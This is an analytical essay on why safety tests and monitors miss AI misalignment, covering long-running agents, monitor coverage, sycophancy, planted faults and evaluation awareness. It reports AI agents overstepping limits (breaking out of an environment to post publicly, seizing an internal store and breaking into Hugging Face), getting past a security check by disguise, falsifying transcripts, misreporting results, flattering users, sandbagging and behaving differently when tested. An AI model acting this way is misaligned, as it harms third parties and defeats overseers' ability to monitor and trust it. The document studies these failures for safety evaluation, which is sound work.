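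Kaur argues that a clean test puts no limit on failures in real use unless the tester can justify a link between the two. She compared the wording of two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they imitate attackers and most real users aren't attacking anything. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Even realistic prompts may not be enough if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better then.

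Observing real use removes much of the mismatch, but someone or something still has to recognise a failure. If a monitor catches only a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

OpenAI's monitor found no cases that deserved its most severe alert in tens of millions of internal sessions. Taking ten million independent sessions as a round number, the highest plausible rate of such cases is 3 in 10 million if the monitor catches every one, and 30 in 10 million if it catches one in ten. If the monitor can't recognise some kind of failure, the clean record sets no limit on how often that kind happens. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same weakness, since a capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that the judge doesn't detect.

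It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. The position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that misalignment has no single, stable definition. People's intentions are often vague, and unless someone specifies them in advance, almost any bad outcome can later be called unintended. The paper also cites a proof that a finite number of observations can't, in general, certify a system's alignment over an unlimited range of inputs.

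Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions, and some kinds of misalignment are just as well specified. For example, a tester can check whether a chatbot finished a task it reported as finished. But if a model deliberately designs second-rate safety experiments, a tester could collect a billion of its designs and still not know which ones to count as failures.

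## What goes unseen when an AI agent works for hours or days?

Most methods for estimating rare failures judge one reply at a time, and many safeguards for AI agents similarly judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes these safeguards as blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. An agent that works for two days may take thousands of actions, and each may pass even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The agent in the earlier example, which switched off a security check with a password from an old file, could get past such safeguards.

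### Weak clues that add up

A little arithmetic shows what a check on single actions gives up. Suppose the odds that a run is heading for serious trouble are 1 to 1,000. The agent then takes ten slightly odd steps, each twice as likely in a run heading for trouble as in an innocent one. A check that considers one step by itself moves the odds to 1 to 500, which is far too little to justify interrupting the work. A monitor that considers all ten steps together doubles the odds ten times:

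1/1,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

The odds are now about even, and a person should take a look.

This calculation treats the steps as independent evidence, which they often aren't. An agent with a good reason to open one unusual file may have the same reason to open nine more. A monitor built on this assumption will stop a lot of innocent work. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

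### One per cent an hour

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a serious deviation in each hour of work, whatever happened in the hours before. The chance of at least one deviation in T hours is 1 − 0.99ᵀ, which is 1% for a one-hour test and 63% for a hundred-hour run.

If the rate were constant, though, long tests would be unnecessary, because a hundred separate one-hour tests would also have a 63% chance of showing a deviation, and testers could run them all at once. Short tests mislead when the rate depends on how long the agent has been working. The table compares the constant rate with two alternatives. In one, the hourly chance starts at 0.02% and grows by 0.02 percentage points every hour. In the other, the agent has a 4.5% chance of deviating each hour on 22% of its tasks and never deviates on the rest.

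| Length of run | Constant rate | Rising rate | Only some tasks are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 15% | 19% |
| 100 hours | 63% | 64% | 22% |

With the rising rate, a hundred-hour run is as dangerous as before, but a hundred one-hour tests have only a 2% chance of revealing the problem. If only some tasks are risky, assuming a constant rate greatly overstates the danger of long runs, because almost every risky task has gone wrong by the hundredth hour and the others never will.

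There is some evidence for both alternatives. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also reported that agents were more likely to join in misconduct when it let them reason for longer. The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Tasks the agents couldn't do also seem to have driven the misconduct. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

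### Failures that earlier tests had not captured

In July 2026, OpenAI described a general-purpose model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. They saw misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's environment was supposed to prevent it from posting there, but the model spent about an hour finding a way out and then followed the contest's instructions. Earlier models had given up at that point, so a test based on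 their behavior might have ended too soon to show the problem. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to obtain them. A security check blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It explained its purpose in comments to the user and in its written reasoning, so anyone who read the whole record would have understood it. The check failed because it covered only a small part of the record, which is much easier to fix than a model that conceals its intentions.

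OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory, assesses what outcome the sequence of actions is working toward, and can pause the session.

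Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI gives no figures, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient because the situations came from the same experience that had shaped the safeguards. Because of randomness, the model also didn't necessarily repeat its misconduct in the replay. Some of the severity ratings are debatable too. One missed command would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

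Tests built from incidents can only cover failures that somebody has seen. They are still a good way to address a common weakness of safety benchmarks, whose writers have to imagine failures in advance. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so testing has to be combined with limited, monitored use.

### A shortage of long tasks

Few test suites contain many long tasks. The best-known measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In May, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements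 above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Even these tasks may not produce very long runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might take only an hour or two to finish a task that takes a person eight hours. METR normally runs each task six times, which gives 186 runs on the long tasks. Even if none of the 186 showed a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about one run in 60 by the rule of three, or higher if runs of the same task tend to fail together.

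METR designed the suite to measure ability, which can conflict with testing safety. Its reviewers do look for runs in which the agent cheated, so the suite can expose some misalignment. But in January, METR revised or removed tasks mostly because they had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. Those changes make sense for measuring ability. However, conflicting instructions preceded the unauthorised GitHub post and impossible tasks preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so a suite without such faults may reveal very little about how agents behave when they encounter them.

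METR published its next big update on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. These additions ease the shortage for tests of ability, but results from one of them suggest that better tests will remain expensive. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful.

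In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate the length of tasks agents can handle in practice, because testers need results they can score mechanically and so favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. If he is right, companies may be slower to trust agents with week-long projects, which would reduce the risk. But the agents would also be working in conditions that the tests mostly leave out.

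### Ten weeks before the alarm

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented failure of this kind. It began in May 2026, when OpenAI agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store that OpenAI had given them for fetching software packages. One agent asked any other that found a missing file to upload it. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May.

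A month later, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, and staff discovered the takeover only after the crash. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they had identified. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet and set up a new message board.

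Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Dubach's blog post, which relays the company's timeline, says the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

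OpenAI made the connection only because agents misbehaved again. On 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff investigated and found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. California's lawsuit instead alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

| What the agents did | When it began | Who or what noticed first | How long it took | Monitoring at the time |
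|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the software store as a message board | 12 May | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks | Staff saw it, but its significance didn't reach the leaders of incident response |
| Took administrator control of the store | 26 June | A security tool | One day to the first alert, nine to discovery of the takeover | Network and system alerts |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Two days for Hugging Face to cut access, nine for OpenAI to make the connection | Network controls, but no monitor reading the agents' reasoning |
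| Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | A security tool | Same day | System alerts |

Even a same-day response to an alert can come too late when an agent works quickly. The last alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. If OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts had applied here, the runs would have been paused about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

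### Reading the record afterwards

Understanding what the agents had done took much longer than stopping them. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

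OpenAI and the investigators also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. A monitor can flag breaking into another company as unacceptable without knowing the motive. But if people with the full record can disagree about why agents took a series of actions, an automated monitor will sometimes misjudge the motive in less obvious cases.

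The record may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues report that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of what the transcript showed, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated differ from those logs. The disagreement matters because a trajectory monitor depends on an accurate record of what the agent did.

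OpenAI's later review of training shows how a summary figure can conceal a trend. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

### Slow to notice, quick to act

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, almost ten weeks after the first message on 12 May. It then acted quickly, blocking the test the same day and announcing its role on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and the outside investigators arrived on 29 July. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August.

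The delay may have exposed gaps in monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The response may also show how readily a company acts once a failure is plain to see, even without a benchmark score. Both readings can be true, and we would expect legibility bias to produce a slow start followed by a rapid response.

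A sensible company would also do this if the problem simply got worse. A break-in at another company deserves more attention than agents leaving each other notes. And since models often cheat on tests, staff who saw the June alert had some reason to think it was ordinary cheating.

The events of early July are harder to explain in this way. By 5 July, staff knew that agents had seized control of an internal system. They treated this as a security flaw, closed the hole and told the software's maker, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or its significance. So staff promptly dealt with the security flaw, a familiar kind of problem, while the agents kept cooperating to get around their restrictions, which didn't fit a familiar category. This is fairly good evidence of legibility bias in OpenAI's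 response, although it comes from one episode that the company described with hindsight.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but more than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages for weeks.

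### How much agent activity do developers monitor?

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began to restore access. That statement was about monitored use of one model by staff. The attack came from test runs, which OpenAI's monitoring did not focus on at the time.

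The main problem was therefore that too little of the agents' work was monitored. Many of their actions were alarming on their own, and a check on single actions would have caught them. OpenAI's auto-review system, which asks another model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out, flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested afterwards, but the company hadn't switched it on for the original tests. OpenAI also estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the attack, and it would still have had to respond to an alert better than it did in June.

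Outsiders can't learn from OpenAI's new monitoring rules what share of its agents' activity the company monitors today. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI examines monitoring that reviews agents' actions after they happen. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published anything about such monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic, and considers what they publish insufficient.

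Both companies test their monitors with made-up transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the delay before detection, along with figures for each stage at which a case can get lost:

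share caught = share monitored × share sent to a reviewer × share the reviewer escalates

Suppose a developer monitors 95% of its agents' activity, its monitoring system sends 72% of the harmful transcripts it sees to a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. The developer would catch about 62% of the misconduct if misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity.

When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the models' tendency to break into systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Suppose the unmonitored 5% of the developer's activity consists of tests without those protections, and misconduct is 100 times as common there. About 84% of all misconduct then goes unmonitored, and the developer catches only about 10% of the total, even though it can truthfully report that it monitors 95% of what its agents do.

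## Can a misaligned model score well on standard safety tests?

Testers can miss misalignment in ordinary conversation as well as in long tasks. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update was misaligned by the company's own standard. Four kinds of review had nevertheless failed to stop its release.

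### Good scores and uneasy testers

| Review | What it covered | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Evidence that the model was useful |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it felt | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | A warning that OpenAI overrode |
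| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure | Could block a launch |
| A/B tests | A small number of users trying the new model | Users seemed to like it | The main reason to launch |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking. It also had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, though, and researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

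OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

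OpenAI believes several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. The tests therefore partly measured what the company had just trained the model to produce, and users would probably have liked the update whether it was better or only more flattering. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it did bear on whether the update had made the model's behaviour worse. As an invented example, suppose one update in ten has a serious fault in its behaviour, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the probability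 of a fault from 10% to 25%. If users like faulty and sound updates equally, a good A/B result leaves it at 25%. Three out of four delays prompted by unease would then be unnecessary, but delaying for further testing may still do less harm than releasing a faulty model to everyone.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to a habit among researchers and engineers, who "trust the measurable over the gut check". He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals, most of them positive. But he notes that odd-feeling models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, so the warning looks clearer now than it did then. He thinks the model's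 flattery was a mistake in training and testing, though some people he knows suspected that OpenAI had done it on purpose.

This is unusually good evidence that legibility bias can lead to a bad decision. OpenAI released a model because of its good scores, but the scores didn't reflect its misalignment, and OpenAI reversed the decision within days of seeing the behaviour. However, sycophancy wasn't especially hard to measure. Researchers had studied it for years, and Lambert mentions a small benchmark for it, Syco-Bench. OpenAI had not made such a test part of its release process, which it then promised to do. The fault was also common enough for users to notice over a weekend, whereas one that appeared once in a million conversations would not have caused a backlash.

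### Training that fixes the test questions

Researchers have also built models that give harmful answers to some prompts but pass standard tests because the tests don't include those prompts. Many of these experiments start from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

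Developers can usually make this bad behaviour disappear from standard tests by mixing harmless examples into the training data or adding harmless training afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) checked whether it was really gone. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of fish recipes that each contained a poisonous ingredient and ordinary recipes without fish. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and asked them again with a reference to the sea. In other experiments, the harmful data was insecure code, and they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as code.

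| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three highlighted questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless examples | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

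A tester who asked only the standard questions would have learned almost nothing about how much insecure code was in the training data. The model trained on fish recipes also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, one of the six benchmarks in Prandi and colleagues' study.

The last row is more encouraging, because the harmless training removed most of the bad behaviour even when the prompt asked for code. Misaligned answers still appeared at a rate of 0.41%, so a tester who collected 800 answers would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one. But she would have to use the coding instruction, and she would have no particular reason to unless she knew what was in the training data.

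Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which adds a line to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, such as permission to cheat on coding tasks. They hope this will keep the model from learning to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on training data in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. With it, seven of the ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers gave the models the inoculating line again, the rate was close to 100%. Some models even called themselves Hitler when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

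These experiments were small and used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A different experiment came closer to this by training GPT-4.1 on answers it had produced itself, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate. The problem may therefore be smaller in commercial models than in these experiments, though neither change eliminated it.

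Anthropic found a similar pattern under more realistic conditions. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat in the kind of environments Anthropic uses for real training. The model became misaligned more broadly, although nobody had trained it directly to be deceptive or hostile. The researchers then gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained when the model was tested as an agent.

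The 70% is the worst result among the agentic tests, and it means that the model misbehaved 70% as often as before, not 70% of the time. Suppose a model originally misbehaves in 30% of both chats and agentic tasks. After safety training, it never misbehaves in chats but still does so in 21% of agentic tasks. If nine-tenths of a company's tests are chats, the model's overall misalignment score falls from 30% to 2.1%. That is a 93% reduction, but a customer who uses the model only as an agent gets a 30% reduction.

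Safety training sometimes generalises beyond its examples. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) examines tasks that have an honest solution but give a model a higher reward for ignoring a restriction. Models learned to break the restrictions frequently, even when such tasks were a minority of the training data, and did the same on new tasks. But when the researchers trained models to respect the restrictions, that behaviour also carried over to new tasks and to changes in wording. The effect of safety training therefore depends on which situations it covers, and a developer can test this by measuring behaviour in situations that the training left out.

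### What planted faults can show

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what a test should find, so a single miss proves that the test has a blind spot. It doesn't show how many commercial models have a similar fault, because researchers don't know in advance what faults those models have.

Anthropic researchers used this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal connected with reward hacking and to conceal that goal. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and three found it. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, and auditors who could only send prompts and read the replies could not reliably identify which ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports both results and notes that such exercises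 can't be repeated with people who have already learned the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B, including secret loyalty to a country and a habit of agreeing with users who were wrong. They planted each behaviour in several ways and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

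When the agent could only chat with a model, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. It found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but the habit of agreeing with users in only 17. That habit is close to the fault OpenAI's testers failed to name in GPT-4o. Some tools raised the agent's success rate considerably, and others lowered it.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour also made a large difference. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received a weaker kind of training against confession, but only 22.2% when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger kind. Since the behaviours were the same, the detection rate depends on how a behaviour was planted as much as on the test.

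Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may help auditors. A fault that arises naturally could be spread more widely through the model. But a commercial model's fault may also be unconcealed, as GPT-4o's was, whereas these models were trained to deny theirs.

Some planted faults are easy to catch. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company and left two others harmless. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the harmless models. The researchers conclude that Anthropic would notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage it. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behavior, so the result doesn't extend to models that do. Three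 saboteurs is also a small sample, since an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

### Does the model behave differently in a test?

A test on realistic prompts can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases in which it suspects a test and in 20% of the others. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of cases, then

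overall rate of misbehaviour = a × 1% + (1 − a) × 20%

If the model classifies 80% of the developer's tests as tests, the developer will measure a misbehavior rate of 4.8%. If it classifies only 10% of real use as tests, the rate there is 18.1%. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more certain of the 4.8% without bringing it closer to the rate customers experience.

To correct for models that recognise tests, a developer could look only at the tests in which the model suspected nothing, but would need to know what the model suspected. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, which researchers call verbalised awareness, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with six models in which a simple statistical tool could distinguish test prompts from real ones using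 each model's internal activity. The tests that arouse no suspicion may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter.

Researchers also distinguish the ability to recognise a test from the tendency to act on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability, because measuring the tendency is still at an early stage. It describes an earlier study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in 2025 was still below a simple human baseline.

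### From a hint to a reason for withholding results

By late 2025, evaluation awareness was already affecting what companies published. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report released with the model and quoted by Willison, didn't include full results from three extreme scenarios, as earlier cards had. These scenarios gave a model the opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. Anthropic left the full results out because Haiku often wrote that the scenarios were tests, and the company didn't trust them to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, in its discussion of awareness that affects the behaviour under test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined in 2026 to give any verdict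 on whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model wrote too often that it was in a test.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model verbalised awareness of being tested less than its predecessor did. But it adds that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Verbalised awareness is an easily measured proxy for actual awareness, and a developer who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that a model didn't know it was being tested.

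In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic now also looks for awareness that a model doesn't express. An AI investigator reads the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the shares of transcripts that reached 6, and Help Net Security gives results from a separate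 test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |

Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 broke out of its sandbox more than six times as often. Something other than awareness, perhaps better training, probably explains most of that difference. Mythos 5.2 may therefore stay in its sandbox for reasons other than recognising the test. The comparison is rough, because the two columns come from different tests and a model may find one more suspicious than the other.

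cheema complains that the card leaves out what a reader most needs to know. Anthropic reports that awareness influenced choices in 43% of transcripts, but gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outsider's test of Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the tester added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have acted as a request to behave well. In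 most of the tester's other honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate of about zero, but closer reading showed that it had sometimes misreported which numbers its solution used.

### When models do worse in the test

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a safety test called Respecting Warnings and in similar situations in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

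The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than the suspicion itself. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was 22.8% when a model instead guessed that the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick will try to ignore it.

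The researchers caution that they could match test cases and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Even so, their findings mean that a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the test result, because it may be better. The size and direction of the error depend on what the model infers the tester wants, which can differ between tests and between models. Infobae also relays OpenAI's warning that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

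Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested often has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who tested 25 models and found that only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between contexts. It also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that verbalised awareness has a limited effect on what models do. Anthropic reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.8, noting "concerning hints" of awareness but only modest effects on its behaviour. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reads Google's safety report on the model as showing much higher awareness than before and mixed evidence on whether it matters.

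These findings are reassuring about the models they cover, but if peralice's comparison holds up, the result may change from one version of a model to the next. One version of Fable cheated at almost the same rate with or without the added line, but the next version's two rates differed more. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect again for each new model.

### A release that tests stopped

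Misaligned models don't always pass safety tests. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it found in its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), based partly on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

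The model had improved in other respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. Jain described how hard it is to get an agent to push through obstacles without overstepping its permission. If OpenAI had judged the model mainly on how much work it completed, as it had judged the GPT-4o update mainly on how much users liked it, the result might have favoured release.

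After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. This is evidence that misalignment can stop a commercial launch. It also shows that evaluation awareness had not made OpenAI's tests useless, because the model failed them.

But OpenAI was acting on a problem it could already see, as it had after the Hugging Face attack two months earlier. The attack had also given the company strong reasons to be careful about agents that exceed their instructions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have stopped a release over the same test results a year earlier.

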